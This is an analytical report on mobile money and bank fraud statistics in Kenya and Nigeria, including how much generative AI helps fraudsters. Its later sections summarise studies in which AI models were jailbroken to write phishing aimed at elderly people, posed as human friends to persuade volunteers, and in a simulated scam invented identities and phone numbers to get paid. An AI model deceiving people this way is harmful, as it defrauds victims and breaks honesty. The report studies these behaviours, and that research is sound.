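| Bank losses through mobile banking | Banks, for the Central Bank | KES 182.4 million (2023) | KES 810.7 million (2024) |
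| SIM-swap investigations | Safaricom | 11 (year to March 2024) | 47 (year to March 2025) |
| Dismissals over fraud | Safaricom | 113 (year to March 2025) | 118 (year to March 2026) |

Njaaga reports in *Banks lose Sh1.9bn to fraud as mobile money scams rise* that banks lost KES 1.9 billion to fraud in 2025 and that mobile money fraud losses totaled KES 1.09 billion in eleven months of 2026.

The KES 811 million and the KES 1.09 billion should not be read as a single rising trend, because mobile banking fraud takes money from a bank account that the customer operates by phone, while mobile money fraud takes it from a wallet such as M-Pesa. The two can also overlap. If a thief moves money from a victim's bank account into an M-Pesa wallet and then withdraws it from an agent, the bank will record a loss and the mobile money provider may also record a fraud.

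The bank figures also cover a different kind of crime from the typical wallet theft. Banks reported 146 mobile banking frauds in 2024, according to Sharp Daily, citing the Central Bank's *Financial Sector Stability Report*, so the average loss was about KES 5.6 million ($43,000). Interpol's figures imply a loss of about KES 4,000 per fraudulent SIM, roughly 1,400 times less. Wallet thefts of that size are very unlikely to be among the banks' 146 cases.

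Because there are so few cases, a few large thefts can move the total. Losses through mobile banking rose by 344% between 2023 and 2024 (Mumanyi, 2026, *Amount lost through cyber fraud (Sh m)*). Safaricom's latest annual report gives an 87% rise in the number of mobile banking frauds. If that refers to the same count, banks recorded about 78 cases in 2023, and the average loss rose from about KES 2.3 million to KES 5.6 million. Most of the increase would then come from larger thefts. Card fraud losses grew even faster, from KES 15.6 million to KES 263.3 million, but *Cyber fraud reported cases* (Wanyoike, 2025) lists only 24 card cases for 2024.

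The Central Bank's figures allow one comparison between money at risk and money lost in the same cases. In 2023 fraudsters put KES 680.9 million at risk and banks lost KES 412.5 million of it, or 61%. In 2024 fraudsters put KES 1.96 billion at risk and banks lost 81% of it. This rise in the share lost is the best Kenyan evidence that attackers gained ground, though it covers only two years and a few hundred cases. It can't be traced to AI, because the Central Bank sorts fraud by channel and not by the tools criminals used.

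If Njaaga's total for 2025 continues the Central Bank's series, growth in bank losses slowed from 287% to about 19%. Equity, however, wrote in its annual report that its fraud losses had "declined materially" over three years, and it credited its digital controls. If institutions decide the outcome, losses should differ between banks in this way, but this is Equity's own account, and a company has good reason to praise its own controls.

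### Why there is no loss rate for M-Pesa

Calculating a loss rate for M-Pesa would require losses and payments from the same system over the same period. M-Pesa handled KES 41.68 trillion in the year to March 2026, while Njaaga's KES 1.09 billion covers mobile money in eleven months of calendar 2026. The periods overlap by at most three months, and Kenya has other mobile money providers. Dividing one figure by the other would give a reassuringly small number with little meaning. Calculating a rate from the banks' KES 811 million would also require the value of payments that customers made through their banks' mobile services, which is missing.

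Counting frauds per payment would create a different problem, because the rate falls when people make more small payments. According to Techweez's *Safaricom Detected 1.25 Billion Cyberattack Attempts in 2026* (2026), the number of M-Pesa payments rose by 25.1% in the year to March 2026, while their value rose by only 8.9%. The average payment fell from about KES 1,030 to KES 900, probably because Safaricom made very small payments free. Even if the number of frauds and the money stolen had stayed the same, the number of frauds per payment would have fallen by a fifth.

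Safaricom reported an 87% reduction in fraud in the year to March 2025, when it introduced nine new AI detection models, and an 82% reduction the next year, against a target of 90%. Both percentages probably compare fraud with some fixed earlier year. If each were a fall from the year before, only about 2% of the original fraud would remain, which is hard to believe when Safaricom still names social engineering as the leading threat to its customers. Wakoba also reports that Safaricom recovered 46% of reported fraud losses in the year to March 2026. This figure is more useful because it is a share of a defined sum, although it leaves out losses that customers never reported.

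### Victims outside the official counts

Household surveys can reach those customers. Visa, citing the 2021 FinAccess survey published by Financial Sector Deepening Kenya, reports that nearly half of Kenyan mobile money users had lost money in the previous 12 months, mainly through phone fraud. That share is very high, and Visa's summary may combine different kinds of losses, such as payments to a wrong number. But even a much lower share would imply losses far above the official totals. If 20 million people, about half of M-Pesa's active customers today, each lost KES 500 in a year, the total would be KES 10 billion, about nine times the mobile money losses that Njaaga reports for 2026.

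In a newer survey by TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, 77% of Kenyan consumers said they had encountered attempted fraud in the second half of the year, allAfrica reported in November 2026. Fraudulent texts reached 41% of them, calls 40%, and deceptive emails, websites and social media posts 39%. The survey shows how common contact with fraudsters has become, but it counts someone who deletes a text the same as someone who loses her savings. Its results also can't be combined with the FinAccess figure to calculate a success rate, because the surveys took place five years apart and used different questions.

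Kenya's National Computer and Cybercrimes Coordination Committee reviewed 102 computer-fraud cases reported between February and July 2026 and found that mobile money was the method of payment or the destination of the funds in 51 of them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The committee classed only 19 cases as mobile money fraud, but that was still the largest single scheme, ahead of investment and foreign-exchange schemes with 16 and cryptocurrency schemes with 12. In many of the other mobile money cases, M-Pesa or a rival service probably carried the money for a scam that began elsewhere. SIM-Swap-Check and Single View can't help a victim who makes such a payment herself. Of the 102 cases, 23 had some sign of SIM or telephone involvement.

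The committee's cases also became more frequent, with 70 of the 102 arriving between May and July. The increase could reflect more fraud or more willingness to report it. After the review, the authorities asked for closer monitoring of high-risk mobile money payments, faster ways to pass cases to phone companies, and more consistent classification of fraud data.

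## What do Nigeria's fraud figures show when read closely?

Nigeria, unlike Kenya, has a yearly total for fraud across its banks and fintech companies. The Central Bank of Nigeria requires these institutions to report fraud to NIBSS through a shared online portal. In June 2026 the central bank published the totals for 2020 to 2025 in *Payments System Vision 2028* (2026), its plan for the country's payments. The amounts in the table come from that plan, as quoted in News Express' *Fraudsters rake in N134bn from banks, customers*, and the case counts come from NIBSS. The share lost and the loss per case are calculated from these figures.

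| Year | "Attempted" fraud | Actual loss | Share lost | Cases | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ₦13.26 billion | ₦11.61 billion | 88% | 101,624 | ₦114,000 |
| 2021 | ₦14.48 billion | ₦12.77 billion | 88% | 123,918 | ₦103,000 |
| 2022 | ₦16.41 billion | ₦14.32 billion | 87% | 101,669 | ₦141,000 |
| 2023 | ₦19.72 billion | ₦17.67 billion | 90% | 95,620 | ₦185,000 |
| 2024 | ₦86.36 billion | ₦52.26 billion | 61% | 70,111 | ₦745,000 |
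| 2025 | ₦37.57 billion | ₦25.85 billion | 69% | 67,518 | ₦383,000 |

Newspapers have sometimes misreported these figures. For example, the Guardian Nigeria's *Banks' fraud-related losses rise by 350% to N52.3b in five years* gives ₦52.3 billion as the loss over five years, but that was the loss for 2024 alone. Losses over the five years to 2024 totaled ₦108.6 billion.

### One insider theft and the 51% fall

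Losses fell by 51% in 2025, to about $19 million, but only because one theft had inflated the 2024 total. The CBN credited the fall to stricter regulation, industry cooperation and better monitoring. It also said that an internal fraud involving ₦30 billion was the main reason losses rose so much in 2024. Premier Oiwoh, the managing director of NIBSS, put the fraud at ₦31.1 billion and said it involved a single entity, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Digital payment fraud drops 51% to N25.85b, Lagos accounts for 63%* (2026). Without that theft, Nigeria's 2024 losses come to between ₦21.2 billion and ₦22.3 billion, and losses rose by 16% to 22% in 2025.

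This adjustment is a little unfair to 2025, because it removes the largest theft from 2024 but leaves 2025's large thefts in place. Removing the largest 2025 case as well would lower the growth rate, perhaps to zero. The full ₦52.26 billion is the better measure of how much money the payment system lost, since insider theft is also fraud. The adjusted figure is better for judging whether the new rules worked, because one institution's failure in 2024 would otherwise make almost any policy adopted afterward look successful.

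Comparing 2025 with 2023 avoids the problem. Losses rose by 46% over those two years while the number of cases fell by 29%.

### Losses as a share of payments

Nigerians also moved more money electronically. Transdigital NG's *CBN's Nigeria Payments System Vision 2028* (2026) gives ₦1.07 quadrillion for 2024, and TechCabal's *Beyond financial inclusion, Nigeria's central bank is chasing regional payments leadership* cites a CBN figure of ₦1.2 quadrillion for 2025. Dividing the losses by these totals gives a loss rate of 0.0049% in 2024 and 0.0022% in 2025, when about ₦2 in every ₦100,000 was lost. Without the insider theft, the 2024 rate would also have been about 0.002%. Ordinary fraud therefore grew roughly in line with payments or slightly faster, but the ₦1.2 quadrillion figure is too rounded to tell which.

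NIBSS calculates its own loss rate from larger payment totals. For 2023 it counted ₦800.9 trillion in payments, while BusinessDay gives ₦611.06 trillion. For 2024 it published a rate of 0.0040%, which implies payments of about ₦1.3 quadrillion, more than the CBN's total for 2025. The next table lists the two sets of totals separately. The lower total for 2022, ₦395 trillion, follows from TechCabal's statement that payments grew by 203.51% between 2022 and 2025.

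| Year | Loss rate, NIBSS payment totals | Loss rate, lower payment totals |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.0028% | 0.0036% |
| 2023 | 0.0022% | 0.0029% |
| 2024 | 0.0040% | 0.0049% |
| 2024 without the insider theft | 0.0016–0.0017% | 0.0020–0.0021% |
| 2025 | – | 0.0022% |

On the lower totals, the fraud rate fell by about a quarter from 2023 to 2025. Comparing NIBSS's 0.0022% for 2023 with the 0.0022% for 2025 would wrongly suggest no change, because the two figures come from different columns.

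According to NIBSS, the loss rate was 0.0053% in 2020 and fell in each of the next three years. With the insider theft left out, it fell again in 2024 on either set of totals, then stayed roughly level in 2025. If AI strongly favored attackers, the loss rate should have risen after chatbots became widely available in late 2022, but it didn't. This is only moderate evidence, because the payment totals include large business transfers that fraudsters may rarely target. When companies move more money, the loss rate falls even if no provider has improved its defenses.

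Nigeria's rate is also about one fourteenth of the 0.03% that Wambugu estimated for mobile money providers. Part of the difference probably comes from the larger payments that pass through Nigerian banks, and part from fraud that is never reported to NIBSS.

At the launch of Payments System Vision 2028, the CBN's governor, Olayemi Cardoso, promised to cut fraud losses to "less than 0.001 per cent of all transactions" by 2028, according to Arise TV's *Cardoso unveils ambitious payments vision*. This could refer to the value of payments or their number. Adesanya, in *CBN Sets 0.001% Fraud Loss Target Under 2028 Payments Vision*, takes it to mean value. That must be right, because Nigeria had already met the target by number. NIBSS counted 95,620 frauds among 11.27 billion transactions in 2023, or 0.0008%.

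To meet the target, the loss rate by value has to fall by more than half. The target allows losses of ₦12 billion on payments of ₦1.2 quadrillion, or about ₦17 billion in 2028 if payments keep growing by 12% a year. TechCabal reports a separate CBN goal of cutting losses by 70% from their 2025 level, which would leave only ₦7.8 billion. That is about half the 2028 figure, so the CBN could meet one goal and miss the other. Another insider theft of ₦30 billion, about 0.0018% of payments in 2028, would make it miss both even if there were no other fraud.

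### What counts as an attempt

Fraudsters kept 87% to 90% of the money recorded as "attempted" fraud in each year from 2020 to 2023, then 61% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. In its report on fraud in 2023, NIBSS defines "attempted" fraud as the total amount that fraudsters stole, and actual loss as the part that nobody recovered. A payment that a bank blocked belongs in neither figure. The share lost therefore measures how much stolen money institutions failed to recover, and its fall after 2023 doesn't show that they prevented more attacks.

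The share of stolen money that appears lost also depends on what each institution chooses to report. A bank that reports only the thefts it couldn't reverse will appear to lose everything stolen from it. In the second quarter of 2022, NIBSS recorded ₦2.0 billion stolen and ₦2.0 billion lost. For the same quarter, the Financial Institutions Training Centre (FITC), which publishes its own figures on bank fraud, found ₦8.78 billion involved in fraud and ₦1.17 billion lost, or 13%, according to Legit.ng's *Top Sources of Fraud in Banks Revealed*. FITC's figure for money involved was over four times NIBSS's, but its figure for losses was little more than half as large.

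The 2024 figure is also hard to interpret because the totals don't show how much of the ₦30 billion insider theft was recovered. If none of it was, fraudsters kept only 39% of what they stole in all the other cases, and recovery then became much worse in 2025. If most of the 2024 recoveries came from the insider case, recovery in the other cases was about as poor as before.

Banks' audited accounts show a much lower share lost. TechCabal's *Three of Nigeria's biggest banks lost $1.56 million to fraud in 2025* reports that Access Holdings, GTCO and UBA lost ₦2.13 billion of the ₦10.29 billion involved in fraud that year, or 20.66%. These banks may well be better than average at stopping fraud, but the comparison with NIBSS's 69% exaggerates how much better, because a bank's accounts record only its own losses. If a customer sends money to a fake seller and the bank refuses a refund, the customer's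 loss doesn't appear in the bank's accounts.

The case counts also suggest that the three groups and NIBSS use different definitions. The groups recorded 47,850 incidents, equal to 71% of NIBSS's count for the whole industry, but their losses equal only 8% of the industry's. If both counts covered the same cases in the same way, the other institutions would have lost an average of ₦1.2 million per case, 27 times the three groups' average of about ₦44,000. Some of that gap may be real, because one huge theft at a smaller institution can raise the average, but most of it probably comes from the different definitions.

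Oiwoh also said that joint action by the industry had prevented about ₦20 billion in losses. The Guardian Nigeria dates this to 2025, while Legit.ng's *N25.85bn in 2025* dates it to 2024. If the ₦20 billion belongs to 2025 and is not already included in the "attempted" total, fraudsters tried to steal at least ₦57.6 billion that year and kept 45% of it. That would be closer to a true success rate, but a proper calculation would require every institution to count the payments it refused.

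The banks' accounts are more useful for comparing banks. GTCO lost 10.4% of the money involved in fraud, UBA 13.6% and Access 39.1%. UBA's losses fell by 45%, from ₦1.14 billion (TechCabal, *UBA lost ₦1.14 billion to fraud in 2024 amid record profits*, 2025) to ₦622 million. GTCO's rose by 69% on almost the same number of cases. Three large banks working under the same rules, and presumably able to buy the same AI, had very different results. This fits the view that institutions decide the outcome, although a few cases can shift results of this size. At Access, 26 cash thefts caused 14% of the year's losses.

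### Fraud that never reaches the portal

Oiwoh said the number of institutions actively reporting fraud had fallen from a peak of 45 in the second quarter of 2024 to 34 in the last quarter of 2025, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The Guardian Nigeria instead says reporting fell "by 34 per cent" in that quarter. A drop from 45 to 34 is 24%, so the newspaper probably mistook the number of institutions for a percentage.

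Reporting was already thin in 2023, when NIBSS received reports from only 60 of the 163 institutions it expected to report, although failing to report breaches a CBN circular. One unnamed bank supplied 52% of the cases, so a change in how it logs small thefts would change the national count. Commercial banks supplied 92% of the cases and 95% of the losses, so the figures include very little from the fintech companies and microfinance banks that many Nigerians use every day.

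Large thefts can also be missing from the official total. NIBSS's list of major incidents in 2023 includes 9,584 unauthorized transfers from a payment company to accounts at 37 institutions, after a fault in the company's system. NIBSS put the impact at ₦22 billion, more than the ₦19.7 billion in "attempted" fraud reported for the whole year, so the official total can't include this incident at its full value. NIBSS acknowledges that institutions didn't report some of the major cases through the portal.

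That omission changes the whole series. If the payment company recovered half of the ₦22 billion, Nigeria's true losses in 2023 were nearly ₦29 billion, more than the 2025 total, and the jump in 2024 would look much smaller. 2024 stands out partly because an institution reported its largest theft.

The fall in reporting could only have lowered the 2025 total, so it strengthens the case that ordinary fraud didn't decline. The size of this effect is uncertain. If the institutions that stopped reporting were small, few cases are missing, since all institutions outside the top four supplied only 24% of cases in 2023. But a single unreported theft as large as the ₦22 billion incident would offset most of the 2025 drop in losses. *Electronic Payment Fraud Trends in Nigeria's Banking Sector* (Ejalonibu, Obot and Nandi, 2026), a working paper from the National Assembly's research institute, warned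 that declining reporting could hide fraud and concluded that the lower losses were not "a definitive victory."

Some victims never tell their bank. Anuforo (2026), in *When digital payments go wrong*, interviewed a man who suspected that someone had used his card details to steal from his account. He made no formal complaint, so his loss is probably missing from the statistics. NIBSS counted 80,658 defrauded customers in 2023, or about one for every 800 people who now hold a Bank Verification Number. In the 2021 Kenyan survey, nearly half of mobile money users said they had lost money within a year. The countries and questions differ, but a gap that wide suggests Nigeria's count misses most small losses.

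Official sources can even differ on whether fraud is rising or falling. In July 2025 the CBN warned that fraud had risen by 45%, according to Nairametrics' *CBN to Nigerian banks act faster against emerging fraud threats* (2026), while NIBSS's case count fell by 27% in 2024 and by another 4% in 2025.

### Did fraud move from one channel to another?

The CBN's yearly comments seem to describe fraud moving from one payment channel to another. In 2021, web payment fraud fell by 43% while fraud at point-of-sale (POS) terminals, the card machines used by shops and agents, rose by 276%. In 2022, fraud at cash machines rose by more than 2,000% while mobile, POS and web fraud fell. In 2023, e-commerce fraud rose by 1,961%. Nairametrics concluded from these swings that fraudsters keep adapting their methods to new technology and payment habits.

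The percentages are dramatic partly because some of the channels are tiny. NIBSS's report on 2023 gives the losses in naira.

| Channel | Loss in 2022 | Loss in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | ₦4.80 billion | ₦5.69 billion | +₦0.89 billion |
| Web | ₦3.48 billion | ₦2.22 billion | −₦1.25 billion |
| POS | ₦2.58 billion | ₦4.42 billion | +₦1.84 billion |
| Internet banking | ₦0.96 billion | ₦4.10 billion | +₦3.13 billion |
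| Cash machines | ₦0.67 billion | ₦0.06 billion | −₦0.61 billion |
| E-commerce | ₦0.05 billion | ₦0.14 billion | +₦0.10 billion |

The CBN attributed the rise in losses in 2023 largely to e-commerce, but e-commerce accounted for less than 1% of that year's losses, and the number of e-commerce cases rose only from 2,416 to 2,449. Internet banking contributed far more to the rise in losses, and NIBSS traced most of the increase in internet banking losses to a ₦2.4 billion internal fraud on corporate accounts at one bank.

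The 2022 surge in cash machine losses was also small. The ₦672 million lost that year was under 5% of all losses, and cash machine losses fell by 91% the next year. A few unusual thefts could explain both the jump and the drop.

Web and POS fraud provide better evidence of displacement. Web fraud fell while POS fraud rose in both 2021 and 2023. In 2023, web losses dropped by ₦1.25 billion and POS losses rose by ₦1.84 billion. Fraudsters may have moved from web to POS, but Nigerians may also have used POS terminals more, which would raise POS fraud even if fraudsters didn't change their methods. Separating these explanations would require a loss rate for each channel and the date of a new defense for web payments that could have pushed fraudsters away.

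The evidence for displacement between institutions is more direct. Oiwoh said NIBSS had seen fraudsters move from one bank to another because the first hadn't reported them. NIBSS runs a portal with the names and photographs of people involved in fraud, but the next bank can find them there only if the last one reported them.

The three banking groups' accounts may show the same movement. Their combined incidents fell by 15%, or about 8,500, in 2025, while the national count fell by only 2,593. If the counts are comparable, cases at all other institutions rose by about 5,900, or 43%, even though fewer institutions were reporting. The definitions may differ too much for that percentage to hold, but this pattern would appear if large banks improved their defenses and fraudsters then turned to weaker institutions.

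### Fewer, larger thefts

By 2025, internet banking had become the channel with the largest losses. It accounted for ₦13.37 billion, or 52% of all losses, but only 4,507 cases, or 7% of the total. The average loss per case rose from about ₦174,000 in 2022 to ₦761,000 in 2023 and nearly ₦3 million in 2025.

Fraud losses outside internet banking fell from ₦13.6 billion in 2023 to ₦12.5 billion in 2025, while the value of payments roughly doubled. Relative to payments, those losses fell by about half. All the growth in Nigeria's fraud losses since 2023 therefore came from internet banking, where the average theft is about 15 times as large as elsewhere.

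In Nigeria, the number of fraud cases fell by 46% between 2021 and 2025 while the average loss almost quadrupled. Cheap AI conversations should have the opposite effect, shifting fraud toward smaller thefts. Inflation explains part of the higher average, and victims and banks are least likely to report small thefts. Still, the official count shows no sign of a surge in small automated scams.

NIBSS also sorts fraud by technique. In 2025, social engineering accounted for 47% of cases and ₦17.84 billion in losses, 69% of the total. Card theft accounted for 17% of cases and robbery for 11%. Losses from social engineering more than doubled from ₦8.03 billion in 2023, while the number of social engineering cases fell by about half, from 62,901 to about 31,700. The average loss per case rose from ₦128,000 to about ₦560,000.

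The social engineering category covers more than deceived customers, so its losses don't establish that fraudsters had become much better at deceiving people, perhaps with AI. Oiwoh described insider abuse as the greatest threat within social engineering, according to Legit.ng. The category's ₦17.84 billion in losses may therefore include thefts in which an employee helped to empty a corporate account, as well as those in which a caller talked a trader out of her PIN. The losses from social engineering and internet banking add up to more than the national total, so at least ₦5.4 billion must be counted in both categories. Many of those thefts were probably large.

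NIBSS's figures for 2023 suggest that institutions have misfiled insider fraud before. The ₦2.4 billion internal fraud can't have been recorded under "internal collusion," because that category totaled only ₦1.04 billion across 15 cases. The closest match is the ₦2.44 billion recorded under hacking of websites and servers.

SIM swaps, which worry Kenyan banks so much, hardly appear in the Nigerian figures. In 2023 NIBSS put them in a group of 14 minor techniques that together had 186 cases and ₦363 million in losses. But a SIM swap usually follows a deception, so a bank could reasonably file it under social engineering. Like the Kenyan figures, NIBSS's don't show which tools fraudsters used.

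## What has generative AI added to the fraudster's side?

Generative AI, software that produces text, speech, images or video on request, can help with almost every step of a fraud. Kenyan and Nigerian loss figures don't record which tools fraudsters used, so evidence of AI's effect has to come from other sources. Controlled experiments show what AI can get people to do, and documented cases show that criminals have used it on real victims. Estimates of how often criminals use it come mostly from companies that sell fraud protection, which have a financial interest in customers worrying about fraud.

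### Writing the first message

A fraudster can use AI to correct, translate or personalize a message. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, AI produces personalized messages 96% faster than people do. The time saved matters much more for a message that mentions the recipient's employer or last purchase than for a fake prize text sent unchanged to thousands of numbers.

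Readers tend to find AI-written phishing messages believable. In the *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) user study, participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic than known phishing emails (4.17 against 3.77) and were less suspicious of them. They were least suspicious of the most personal emails and the most credible senders. But such ratings don't reliably predict losses. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports that earlier findings on how well AI phishing persuades people are mixed, and notes that a cheap message still fails if its story doesn't fit the recipient's working life.

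*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing messages on 108 older volunteers recruited through two organizations in California. The volunteers were told only that the study was about emails, and each received one to three messages. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link. No comparison group received messages written by people, so the result doesn't show whether AI did better than an ordinary scammer. After a click, a scammer also needs several more steps to get the victim's money. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

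The best evidence of what criminals do with generative AI comes from Southeast Asia. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the region's scam compounds, where gangs force trafficked people to defraud strangers online. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to improve the tone of their drafts, suggest replies to victims' messages, and translate into Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian.

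Three of those languages are widely spoken in Africa, though the list doesn't include Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. Translation also helps foreign gangs more than local ones. A fraudster from Mombasa can already speak his victims' language, so the main effect of AI translation may be to bring in competitors from abroad.

### Holding the conversation

The compounds specialize in romance baiting, in which a scammer poses as a friend or romantic partner for weeks before steering the victim toward a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues examined a division of about 300 people, where 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and win their trust by text.

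To test whether AI could do that work, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent programmed to make typing errors, pause before replying and go offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI agent more and sent it most of their messages.

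These percentages correspond to ten people and four people, so the difference is six volunteers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool from the AI agent and a puzzle game from the humans, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity tool. Unlike real victims, the volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. The study is good evidence that AI can pass as a friend for a week, but weak evidence that it is more than twice as persuasive as a real scammer.

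*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that compared an AI model with 18 professional fundraisers. The 2,888 participants each received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation with the AI model or a fundraiser, or one about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI model raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

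The experiment involved an honest request from a well-known charity, so it doesn't give a success rate for fraud. But the researchers' explanation for AI's advantage is relevant to fraud. In their experiments on political opinions, AI sent replies of about 294 words in under a second, while champion debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters they had coached. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which moved their opinions about as much as true ones did.

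A mobile money scam usually arrives as a phone call or a short text, with no room for a 300-word argument. AI should lose most of its persuasive advantage against a customer with a basic phone, and keep more of it on WhatsApp. It could still hold many more conversations at once than a person can.

Squire's simulated furniture scam suggests a limit to those conversations. Three of the four types of simulated buyer paid in about 90% of the conversations that the AI seller did not refuse. The fourth wanted proof that the seller was a real person who could be found, and paid in only 21%. Some models got past this buyer by inventing an identity. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and was paid every time. A payment screen that shows the recipient's registered name would expose an invented name, unless the fraudster gave the name on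 the mule account.

Gressel and colleagues heard of no scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. That seems to conflict with Squire's cost of 1.5 cents per conversation, but her chats usually ended within a few messages, while romance baiting takes weeks. The interviews also ended in 2025. Senior staff took over from ordinary workers when it was time to extract the money, and the researchers expect people to keep that job for longer.

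INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* lists romance baiting among the widespread scams in West Africa. In its survey of African police and cybersecurity agencies, 72% of countries reported scam centers, though only 25% called them "very" or "extremely" present. INTERPOL says AI contributes personalized lures, cloned voices and fake testimonials to these operations. The report does not describe a case in Kenya or Nigeria in which software conducted the conversation with the victim.

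### Cloned voices

Phone calls are central to mobile money fraud, so convincing artificial speech could matter more in Kenya than convincing email. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners heard the openings of scam calls and did worse than chance at telling human voices from commercial speech software. The clips lasted 10 to 15 seconds and used only American male voices, so the test doesn't show how a Kenyan customer would judge a longer call in Swahili.

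Voice cloning copies a particular person's voice from a short recording. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a study in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time and mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time.

A cloned voice is useful only when the victim knows the real one. Someone posing as Safaricom customer support doesn't need a clone, because customers don't know what the support staff sound like. Cloning should therefore add most to frauds where the caller poses as a relative in trouble or the victim's boss. Face swapping is useful for the same reason, because the victim has seen photographs of a particular person and wants to check that the person exists. The insiders in the compounds described brief video calls with a swapped face as routine.

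There is little evidence of African cases. INTERPOL states that criminals have used AI audio and video to impersonate officials, executives and family members, but does not name a theft that depended on a cloned voice. WeeTracker's *AI Proves Both Poison & Antidote* (2025) reports that a scam using a deepfake (fabricated audio or video of a real person) targeted an employee of the cryptocurrency company Luno in South Africa. Nigerian trade coverage by Techpoint Africa lists cloned voices among the threats to telephone banking but cites no case.

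### Fake videos of trusted people

The clearest African cases involve investment scams. INTERPOL reports that a deepfake video of a prominent Ugandan promoted a fraudulent scheme that took more than $2 million before the authorities intervened. It cites a news article about a warning from the Ugandan billionaire Sudhir Ruparelia, whose image the fraudsters had used. Two other schemes, Optcoin and AfriQuantumX, used deepfakes of national leaders and social media influencers to advertise fake AI trading platforms. INTERPOL cites a Kenyan personal finance site's list of scams in which Kenyans lost money in 2025 for those two schemes.

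These cases show that fraudsters have used AI to reach victims in East Africa, but they don't show how many victims would have invested without the video. Fraudsters were already inventing endorsements, and a scheme can grow large without deepfakes. Zambian police identified 65,000 people who lost an estimated $300 million to a cryptocurrency scheme, according to INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025). INTERPOL mentions the scheme's extensive advertising and promises of high returns, but not AI.

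Investment scams also make up most of the AI-related losses that Americans report. In 2025, victims linked AI to $632 million of the $8.6 billion they lost to investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

### Forged faces and documents

AI could matter most in opening mule accounts, since a steady supply of convincing false identities would let a gang rob more people. Criminals can combine stolen personal details with an AI-generated face to create what the industry calls a synthetic identity. They can also use fake video to try to pass a liveness check, which tests whether the person on camera is physically present.

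The main figures come from Smile ID, which sells identity checks to African banks and fintech companies. WeeTracker reports that the company analyzed 110 million checks and found a sevenfold rise in deepfake incidents late in 2024. But the share of checks it classed as fraudulent for the whole year fell to 25%, which WeeTracker calls a 4% improvement. A rate that high almost certainly includes suspicious or failed checks as well as proven fraud. If deepfakes rose sevenfold while the overall fraud rate fell, they probably started from a very small base or replaced cruder forgeries.

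INTERPOL repeats the sevenfold rise as an increase "throughout Africa," although the data come from one company's customers. Its evidence that synthetic identities are spreading in Central Africa comes from Sumsub, another company that sells identity checks. Both companies can count only the forgeries they catch, so a rise in their figures could mean more attacks or better detection.

For Nigeria, Techpoint Africa explains how a fake video might defeat an identity check, but it does not name a bank where this has happened. It also gives a forecast that AI-driven phishing and impersonation will grow by about 70% in 2026. It reports that criminals were selling 15,000 complete identity profiles from West Africa on underground forums in February 2026, which gives forgers plenty of genuine data to work with.

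Fraudsters can also recruit real people, which is cheaper than making identities with AI. A gang that recruits someone through a fake job advertisement gets a real face that will pass any liveness check. INTERPOL cites a Sumsub survey of Africans exposed to fraud, in which almost 77% had heard of money muling but only 12% understood its legal consequences or saw it as a crime. AI-made identities will become attractive when they cost less than recruiting people, or when gangs run short of recruits.

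### Does AI account for 55% of African cybercrime?

In August 2026 INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa," but 55% is the share of surveyed countries that said they saw AI in cybercrime cases "occasionally" (47%) or "frequently" (8%), not the share of cases. Newspapers and trade magazines repeated the claim, including Infosecurity Magazine in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*. EconoTimes' *Nigeria's Payment Fraud Losses Fell 51% As Africa's Cybercrime Losses Rose* (2026) is a rare report that describes the figure correctly.

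Since 36 countries answered, the percentages correspond to 17 countries and three. The survey result would be the same if AI appeared in one case out of fifty in each of the 17 countries that answered "occasionally." The respondents were also poorly placed to know how often AI was used, as only 22% of digital forensics units in the same survey had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats.

INTERPOL also reported that cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of victims from 35,000 to 87,000, "driven primarily" by AI-facilitated scams and other automated methods. It cites a Microsoft report for the losses, but the figures match the results of two of its own police operations, given in INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* for 2024 and CyberScoop's *Interpol-led crackdown disrupts cybercrime networks in Africa* for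 2025.

| Operation | Victims identified | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Serengeti (September–October 2024) | 35,000 | $193 million |
| Serengeti 2.0 (June–August 2025) | 87,858 | $485 million |
| Serengeti 2.0 without the Zambian scheme | about 22,900 | about $185 million |

The apparent doubling therefore almost certainly reflects which cases police happened to pursue in two campaigns that differed in length and in the countries they covered. Without the Zambian cryptocurrency scheme, both the number of victims and the losses would have fallen. One case produced the trend, as with Nigeria's insider theft in 2024, and INTERPOL's account of the Zambian scheme doesn't mention AI.

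INTERPOL's figure of a 327% rise in Kenyan SIM-swap fraud describes Safaricom's caseload, since the footnote cites an article about the company's investigations.

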